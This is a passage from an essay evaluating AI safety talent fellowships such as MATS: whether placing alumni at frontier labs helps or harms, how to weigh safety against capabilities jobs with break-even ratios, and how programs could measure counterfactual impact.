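Habryka also argued, in the comments on Kidd's essay, that working at the labs has led a great many researchers to publicly play down how dangerous AI is and how hard it will be to make safe. He considers this a major harm because he thinks the main achievement of safety research so far has been evidence of how hard alignment is. Carlsmith is a counterexample, since he joined Anthropic while publicly putting the chance of disaster in double digits. But he had an established reputation and a plan for leaving. A junior researcher with neither might keep quiet, and outsiders would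 not be able to tell.

Insiders could in principle correct a misleading picture by blowing the whistle. Rogero doubts that new hires will learn enough to do this, and notes that a company can move a known whistleblower away from sensitive work even where the law forbids firing them. Someone who can blow the whistle only once may also wait too long for unmistakable evidence. One of Ellen's critics expected staff to speak out once a lab came close to a truly dangerous system, but Ellen wanted them to expose unlawful or harmful conduct much earlier, before the companies became too powerful to restrain.

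One test of whether insiders hold a lab to its promises is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the protections the company must have in place as its models become more dangerous. *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* objected in May 2025 that Anthropic had quietly weakened the security requirement in its ASL-3 protections about a week before announcing that they were in place. The standard no longer covered theft of a model by employees who had any access to the systems that process it. Anthropic called the change minor, but Greenblatt was not so sure, because outsiders did not know how many employees had such access.

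In February 2026 Anthropic went further and rewrote the policy, dropping its pledge to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Few companies have employed so many people who joined because they worry about AI risk, so if safety staff could make a lab keep an inconvenient promise, it should have happened there. The revision doesn't prove that they tried and failed, since some may have supported it, perhaps because they shared Karnofsky's view that rivals would carry on regardless. Either way, a fellowship can't assume that placing alumni inside a company will make the company keep its commitments.

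A participant in the 2026 discussion of METR said that many people had joined the labs to work on commitments of this kind. The participant thought that the commitments "didn't pan out" and that the people who had joined because of them were now very unlikely to leave.

### Influence over the field

Labs can also shape what fellows study before hiring anyone, because fellows choose projects with future employers in mind. Akash thought some people want to join a lab because they like its research, while others take up that research because they want to join the lab. In the winter 2023-24 program, only 8% of fellows worked on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, and 3% on formal verification, which tries to prove that a system meets its specification. Frontier labs have large teams for interpretability but not for either of these subjects.

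MATS's choice of mentors has changed in the same direction. A commenter on *Simon Lermen's Shortform* noted that only two of five mentors recently listed under "agency" worked on its basic principles, compared with about six in an early cohort, which had fewer mentors overall. The commenter suspected that the share of mentors employed by labs had grown too, but gave no count. Kidd himself has described a shift from theoretical to empirical mentors and research agendas.

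Habryka blames incentives for the change. Companies hiring machine learning researchers have the most money and some of the most prestigious jobs, so a program that follows demand will train people for them. Another of Kidd's commenters extended the argument to founders and funders. Unlike a business, which can judge its work by how customers respond, a safety nonprofit has to rely on the opinions of funders, labs and its professional circle in the Bay Area. The commenter expected new organisations to drift towards work that the labs want or approve of, because many of the most respected safety researchers work at the labs and the largest funder has long held views close to Anthropic's.

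Part of the shift has a more innocent explanation. Researchers in 2022 had few capable models to study and can now run experiments that were impossible then, so a mentor who chose projects purely for their value might also have moved towards experiments. Pressure for quick results doesn't come only from labs. One MATS mentor noted that fellows' careers benefit most from projects that others can easily judge, and had started to select people who would be happy to spend the whole program thinking.

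Kidd takes the risk of an echo chamber seriously, especially where highly paid lab staff and nonprofit funders are close. MATS picks some mentors for diversity, puts people with divergent views on its selection committee and requires them to declare conflicts of interest. A critic replied that MATS is still responsible for its choices when it relies on a committee, and accused it of removing nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment. Kidd said this referred to two people, and that the decision had drawn on expert judgement and feedback from past fellows. The critic, who also called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation they had encountered, thought that most of the field shared the same mistaken priorities. If so, the labs' influence only partly explains those priorities.

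### Did field-building create the labs?

The broadest charge against field-building is that it helped create the frontier labs. People worried about catastrophic risk from AI helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and one commenter argued that if those companies count as results of field-building, its record so far is probably strongly negative. On that view, today's fellowships are repeating on a larger scale what happened to Scholl's recruit.

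Asya Bergal, who works on field-building grants at Coefficient Giving, found the argument unpersuasive. She replied that anyone who blames field-building for the labs must also credit it with the wider movement to prevent catastrophic risks. She doubts that AI would have arrived much later without that movement, and thinks the world would have faced the same dangers with less understanding and less time to prepare. Although Scholl worries about paradoxical impact, he takes a similar view and can hardly imagine a world that survives advanced AI without anyone having made the problem known.

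Habryka agrees that the benefits must be counted as broadly as the costs. These benefits include a public record of people who warned about AI for years out of altruism, and whom others now consult about what to do. He thinks this could outweigh the harm from speeding up AI, but still finds it "pretty plausible" that field-building has been strongly negative.

Bergal's reply is more convincing about the present than about the past. When DeepMind and OpenAI began, a few founders and early funders could greatly affect how soon anyone built powerful AI. So much money and talent now flow into AI from elsewhere that one more alumnus at a lab will speed up its development far less. An alumnus who founded a new frontier company could still do as much harm as those early founders could.

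## What should a fellowship count as success?

A fellowship whose alumni go into both safety and capabilities work needs a way to weigh one against the other. One option is the break-even ratio, the number of capabilities hires whose harm would cancel the good done by one safety hire. In a May 2023 post for MATS, Kidd estimated that one additional typical fellow working on safety would offset five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers. By 2026 he thought the number was probably closer to 100, though he did not consider 10 crazy.

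Kidd's main reason in 2023 was neglectedness. When few people work on a problem, much of the easiest useful work is still undone, so an extra person adds more. He also thought that most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation", which brings dangerous AI no closer. Even a cohort that produced one to five capabilities researchers, which he considered very unlikely, would therefore do far more good than harm. If alumni take eight safety jobs for every capabilities job, as Kidd reported in 2026, the good is 800 times the harm at a break-even ratio of 100, and 80 times the harm at a ratio of 10.

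These estimates are for the median capabilities researcher. Kidd's point about image generation does not apply to someone on a frontier lab's pretraining team, whose break-even ratio could be far lower.

A commenter illustrated the effect of neglectedness with made-up numbers. Suppose the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 to each group. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1, because the capabilities group grows by 5% and the safety group by 50%. The commenter considered this even split a very pessimistic assumption about MATS.

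The example was a reply to someone worried that field-building leaves less time before powerful AI arrives, and a better ratio does not fully answer that worry. Suppose building a dangerous system takes 100,000 researcher-years and progress depends only on the number of researchers. Then 10,000 capabilities researchers would build it in ten years, and 10,500 would build it almost six months sooner. Safety researchers would still do more work in the shorter time, about 14,300 researcher-years instead of 10,000. But some preparation depends more on elapsed time than on the number of researchers. Governments need time to pass laws and negotiate treaties, and some research has to wait for earlier results. Someone who thinks those are the main obstacles could reasonably reject the trade.

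Another commenter shared Ellen's worry that safety methods can speed up capabilities work and doubted that methods for today's models would show how to control a system much smarter than people. On that view, some safety jobs should count partly as capabilities jobs.

### A worked example

The following example is only an illustration. It uses the rough MATS shares from Kidd and from the online discussion of capabilities work, which may not come from the same survey. Of 100 alumni, 58 do safety work outside companies, 22 do safety work at for-profit companies and 10 do capabilities work. The other ten do something unrelated and count as zero. Let each safety job outside a company be worth 1, each safety job at a company be worth *w*, and each capabilities job do harm *h*. The net effect is then:

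58 + 22*w* − 10*h*

If a safety job at a company is worth as much as one outside (*w* = 1), the total is positive when *h* is below 8. If a company safety job does as much harm as an outside job does good (*w* = −1), the total is positive when *h* is below 3.6.

This calculation credits the fellowship with every job its alumni hold, but counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the program. Suppose the program caused only 10% of the 80 safety jobs, because most of those fellows would have found such work anyway, but caused 80% of the ten capabilities jobs, because it gave people skills and contacts they would otherwise have lacked. The program then added eight safety jobs and eight capabilities jobs. With *w* = 1, it now does net harm if *h* is greater than 1.

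One could just as easily assume the opposite. If the program caused half of the safety jobs and a tenth of the capabilities jobs, it added 40 safety jobs and one capabilities job. The table gives the break-even value of *h* in each case, assuming the program caused the same share of company safety jobs as of other safety jobs.

| Value of a company safety job (*w*) | Program caused every job | Program caused 10% of safety jobs and 80% of capabilities jobs | Program caused 50% of safety jobs and 10% of capabilities jobs |
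|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 40 |
| 0 | 5.8 | 0.73 | 29 |
| −1 | 3.6 | 0.45 | 18 |

Kidd's break-even ratios of 10 and 100 correspond to an *h* of 0.1 and 0.01, and at either value the program does good in every cell of the table. A critic who thinks a capabilities hire does twice as much harm as an outside safety researcher does good (*h* = 2) would consider the program harmful throughout the middle column and beneficial everywhere else. If *w* falls below about −2.6, the program does net harm even if capabilities jobs do no harm, because the harm from the 22 company jobs outweighs the good from the other 58.

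Better placement counts could correct the 58, the 22 and the 10, but they would not measure *w*, *h* or what the program caused. People who agree on every placement can therefore still disagree about whether the fellowship did any good.

### What would fellows have done anyway?

In his 2023 post, Kidd also said he believed most fellows would have worked in AI without MATS, because the median fellow was a master's or PhD student in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. MATS advertised mainly through AI safety channels and paid much less than an industry internship, partly to put off people who only wanted a career in AI.

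If Kidd was right, MATS led few people into capabilities jobs. It may have kept some out, and a fellow who switches from capabilities to safety means one fewer person doing the former and one more doing the latter. But recruits who already care about AI safety are more likely to have found safety work without the program. Advertising more widely would reach people whose careers MATS could change more, but some of them would have little interest in reducing risk.

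In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to the field, checked how 17 programs evaluate themselves. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. Among MATS alumni, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters suspects that people that keen would probably have gone into alignment research anyway.

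Kidd replied that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, even if many would have been hired eventually. That is a reasonable goal, but it calls for a different measure than the number of placements. If a fellow reaches a job one year earlier, the program has added a year of work, but counting the placement credits it with a whole career. Kidd cited an older survey in which 10% of alumni said MATS had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. In the same survey, 78% thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Thomas-Walters objected to combining those two answers, since "possibly" commits a respondent to very little.

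Funders have relied on similar evidence. Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) starts from the argument that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety may achieve more than they would by spending the same time on research. Her team at Coefficient Giving gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In 2023, the team surveyed 329 people who were doing, or seemed likely to do, useful work on catastrophic risks. Of these, 60% named a program or organisation that the team funded among the four biggest influences on their careers. University groups were named most often, by 25%. Only 2% named MATS, which was small in the years the survey mostly covered.

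Bergal warns that her team found some respondents through the organisations it was assessing, and that people may have named its grantees because they knew who was asking. The sample also consists of people the team considered promising for work on catastrophic risks, so it would largely miss anyone whom a program had sent into capabilities work. The survey is decent evidence that programs change careers, but much weaker evidence about how often they change them for the worse.

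### Do placements make a good target?

A program that wants more placements can train its fellows better, or it can admit people whom employers already want to hire. The second approach is easier but adds less, and it favours whatever skills the largest employers want at the time. MATS found in its 2025 interviews that employers strongly preferred people who can quickly run experiments on an existing agenda, although MATS thought training people to set new agendas might do more good. Most of the technical organisations it interviewed expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments.

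Kidd and Habryka argued about this in the comments on Kidd's essay about founders. Kidd said that MATS had raised its standards with every program for four years. It accepted 4.3% of applicants in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who finished the application, down from 33% of applicants in summer 2022. He added that mentors' ratings, placements and scores on the CodeSignal coding test had all risen consistently.

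Habryka thought it obvious that the median fellow had become worse over the last few cohorts. He said that by the end of a program, half the fellows could not really explain why AI might threaten human existence. A falling acceptance rate did not reassure him, because a program that offers prestige and a path to well-paid jobs attracts many people who apply for those reasons. He guessed that ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted machine learning skill and little else.

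Kidd rejected the claim about half the fellows but largely accepted the explanation for the ratings. He agreed that more mentors cared mainly about how well a fellow carries out research, and considered this "a feature, not a bug". Someone who had been a fellow in both the fourth and eighth cohorts said that quality had perhaps slipped a little and fewer people stood out, but that the fourth cohort had also included more very weak fellows. They added that most people in the eighth cohort were very concerned about existential risk, though some seemed never to have thought about it.

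MATS's own data support Kidd less than he suggested. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports average mentor ratings of 7.20, 7.34 and 7.16 out of 10 for the sixth, seventh and eighth cohorts, the latest available when he wrote. The ninth cohort later averaged 7.52. These figures show neither a consistent rise nor the decline Habryka described. Ratings may have risen before the sixth cohort, though, and holding them steady while the program grew is an achievement.

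The CodeSignal coding test is a clearer example of a misleading measure. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that applicants with higher scores were more likely to get in. A randomly chosen accepted applicant outscored a randomly chosen unaccepted one 70% to 78% of the time. Among fellows, however, scores barely correlated with mentors' ratings (−0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in three cohorts). In the first two of these cohorts, better coders tended to be rated somewhat lower for commitment to the mission. The samples had only 57 to 71 people, and most weak coders had already been filtered out, which makes any relationship harder to detect. Even so, rising CodeSignal scores are poor evidence that fellows are getting better.

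Mentors give separate ratings for technical skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment, but MATS (2026) found that a single overall impression explained 60% to 70% of the variation in these ratings. A mentor who admires someone's experiments may also rate their motives highly. So we can't tell from the ratings whether MATS is selecting people who will keep their motives at a lab or people a lab would want to hire.

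### What could programs measure instead?

The easiest improvement is to report jobs by lab and by team. Much of the information is already on LinkedIn, and a program could publish totals without naming anyone. Readers could then apply their own values of *w*. For example, someone who trusts Anthropic's interpretability team but objects to its product work could count the two differently. A reader asked for such a breakdown under Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, and Clay offered to revisit the data. The reader also pointed out that the breakdown would not show whether the fellowship had caused the jobs.

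Programs also need to follow alumni for longer. Kidd says that MATS's most important results, such as new organisations and leading roles on safety teams, typically take 6 to 18 months to appear. One commenter on Thomas-Walters's audit suggested following alumni for three to five years to find out whether a program had sped up their careers. Following them that long would also show whether those who leave labs take their skills to governments and nonprofits.

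Thomas-Walters proposes measuring a program's effect by comparing the fellows who barely got in with the applicants who barely missed out, a method called regression discontinuity design. The two groups should be about equally able, so a later difference between them is probably due to the program. The main outcome would be full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admissions decision. Researchers could use old application scores and public career records, with consent or another legal basis. Most cohorts are too small to study alone, so several programs would have to pool their results. Counting capabilities jobs in the same study would also provide estimates of the two percentages that had to be made up for the worked example.

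MATS put about 63 applicants on a waiting list in summer 2026, and they could serve as a comparison group. But each mentor ranks applicants separately, so MATS has no single cutoff. Applicants who narrowly miss MATS may also join another fellowship. A study would then be comparing MATS with its closest substitutes, which could make fellowships as a whole look less useful than they are.

An organiser at ML4Good, which runs AI safety training courses, objected that a study of borderline applicants would miss the top three participants, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined. After its summer 2023 program, MATS also thought it plausible that between one and five people accounted for most of its impact. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to have succeeded without help. Both points are fair, and they suggest using the study of borderline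 applicants to decide whether a program should grow, while looking at its most successful alumni case by case.

Another commenter suggested going further and choosing at random among the best applicants. Kidd objected that powerful AI may be only a few years away, that every cohort counts, and that mentors volunteer their time and would not accept fellows they had not chosen. He called mentors, not fellows, MATS's main client. Those are serious objections to a lottery, but not to a study of past applicants, which would not change who gets in.

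New organisations are easier to credit to a program, because founders can often say what made the difference. Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS, where he developed its agenda and found its first staff. But founding has the same problem as placement, because an organisation's value depends on what it does. Habryka's central examples of founders in AI safety were the people who started Anthropic and OpenAI, and arguably DeepMind. Kidd replied with a list of nonprofits and safety companies. He knew of only two startups with roots in AI safety that sold training environments or datasets to labs, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted safety. Habryka expected many more such startups within two years and offered to bet on it.

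Habryka has also suggested judging work by the incentives in the jobs it leads people into. He thinks the work is probably bad if those incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, and probably good if the main incentive is to help others understand what is happening, with some reward for being accurate. He called this the best short version he had and did not claim it could sort every case.

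By this test, most lab safety jobs would count against a fellowship even when the work is useful, because the employer makes its money from more capable models. A job at an independent evaluator would usually count in its favour. Unlike job titles, the test reflects the pressures people face over what they publish, which can be very different for two people doing the same interpretability research. But safeguards that only a lab can install, such as the jailbreak defence that Anthropic's fellow developed, would earn a fellowship no credit. The test will appeal most to people who think public understanding matters more than technical research. One of them, commenting on Bergal's essay, argued that very little of the field's impact comes from research and called it "a plus not a minus" if recruitment produced few new lab employees.

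A fellowship can report its results well without taking a side on whether alumni joining frontier labs is a success or a harm. It could publish how many alumni took jobs at each lab and in which roles, estimate how many would not have taken those jobs without the fellowship, and state the value it places on each kind of job. A funder who disagreed with those values could then recalculate the total using their own.

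### What have programs and funders changed?

One planned change was Kidd's 2024 workshop on lab safety culture. Such sessions may get little attention. Kidd later said that MATS's strategy workshops and reading groups had generally drawn little interest compared with its seminars. One commenter suspected that fellows were too busy competing for extension funding.

MATS made a larger change in autumn 2026, when it opened a track for people who want to start or run organisations. *Founding and Field-Building* says that the field has more promising ideas than people able to manage them, and that money is growing faster than organisations can use it. Fellows build and launch something new with advice from founders and chief executives. The track gives MATS a way to succeed that does not depend on labs hiring its fellows, though the description does not rule out founding a company that sells to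 labs.

Bergal goes further than MATS in ranking the options. She thinks many of the people large safety organisations are only just hiring, including those on Anthropic's safety teams, could found or help lead a field-building organisation and would do more good there. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told her he did not know how many of them could do this, but that those who could should strongly consider it. Her preferred projects include workshops for policymakers and journalists, and events that bring together people who disagree about AI, none of which would appear in a count of lab placements.

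Programs have also started to improve their evidence. After Thomas-Walters's audit, ML4Good published an impact assessment it had used only in a funding application, and said it would aim to compare its next cohort with rejected applicants. In September 2026, MATS advertised for someone to build a reliable record of alumni outcomes. The advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), says MATS's understanding of its own impact is "more qualitative than it should be" and sets the standard as "counterfactual, marginal impact — not raw outcome counts".

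Kidd says that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but has never published the results. He doubts that an outside evaluator would necessarily do better, because few people have the expertise to judge safety research. Several commenters replied that publishing the results would let others check the reasoning and help programs learn from one another. Coefficient Giving has noticed that its applicants track outcomes in very different ways, and is considering a project to set clearer standards. Because it funds so many of these programs, it could require them all to report alumni jobs by lab and role in the same format, so that no program would look worse just for publishing first.
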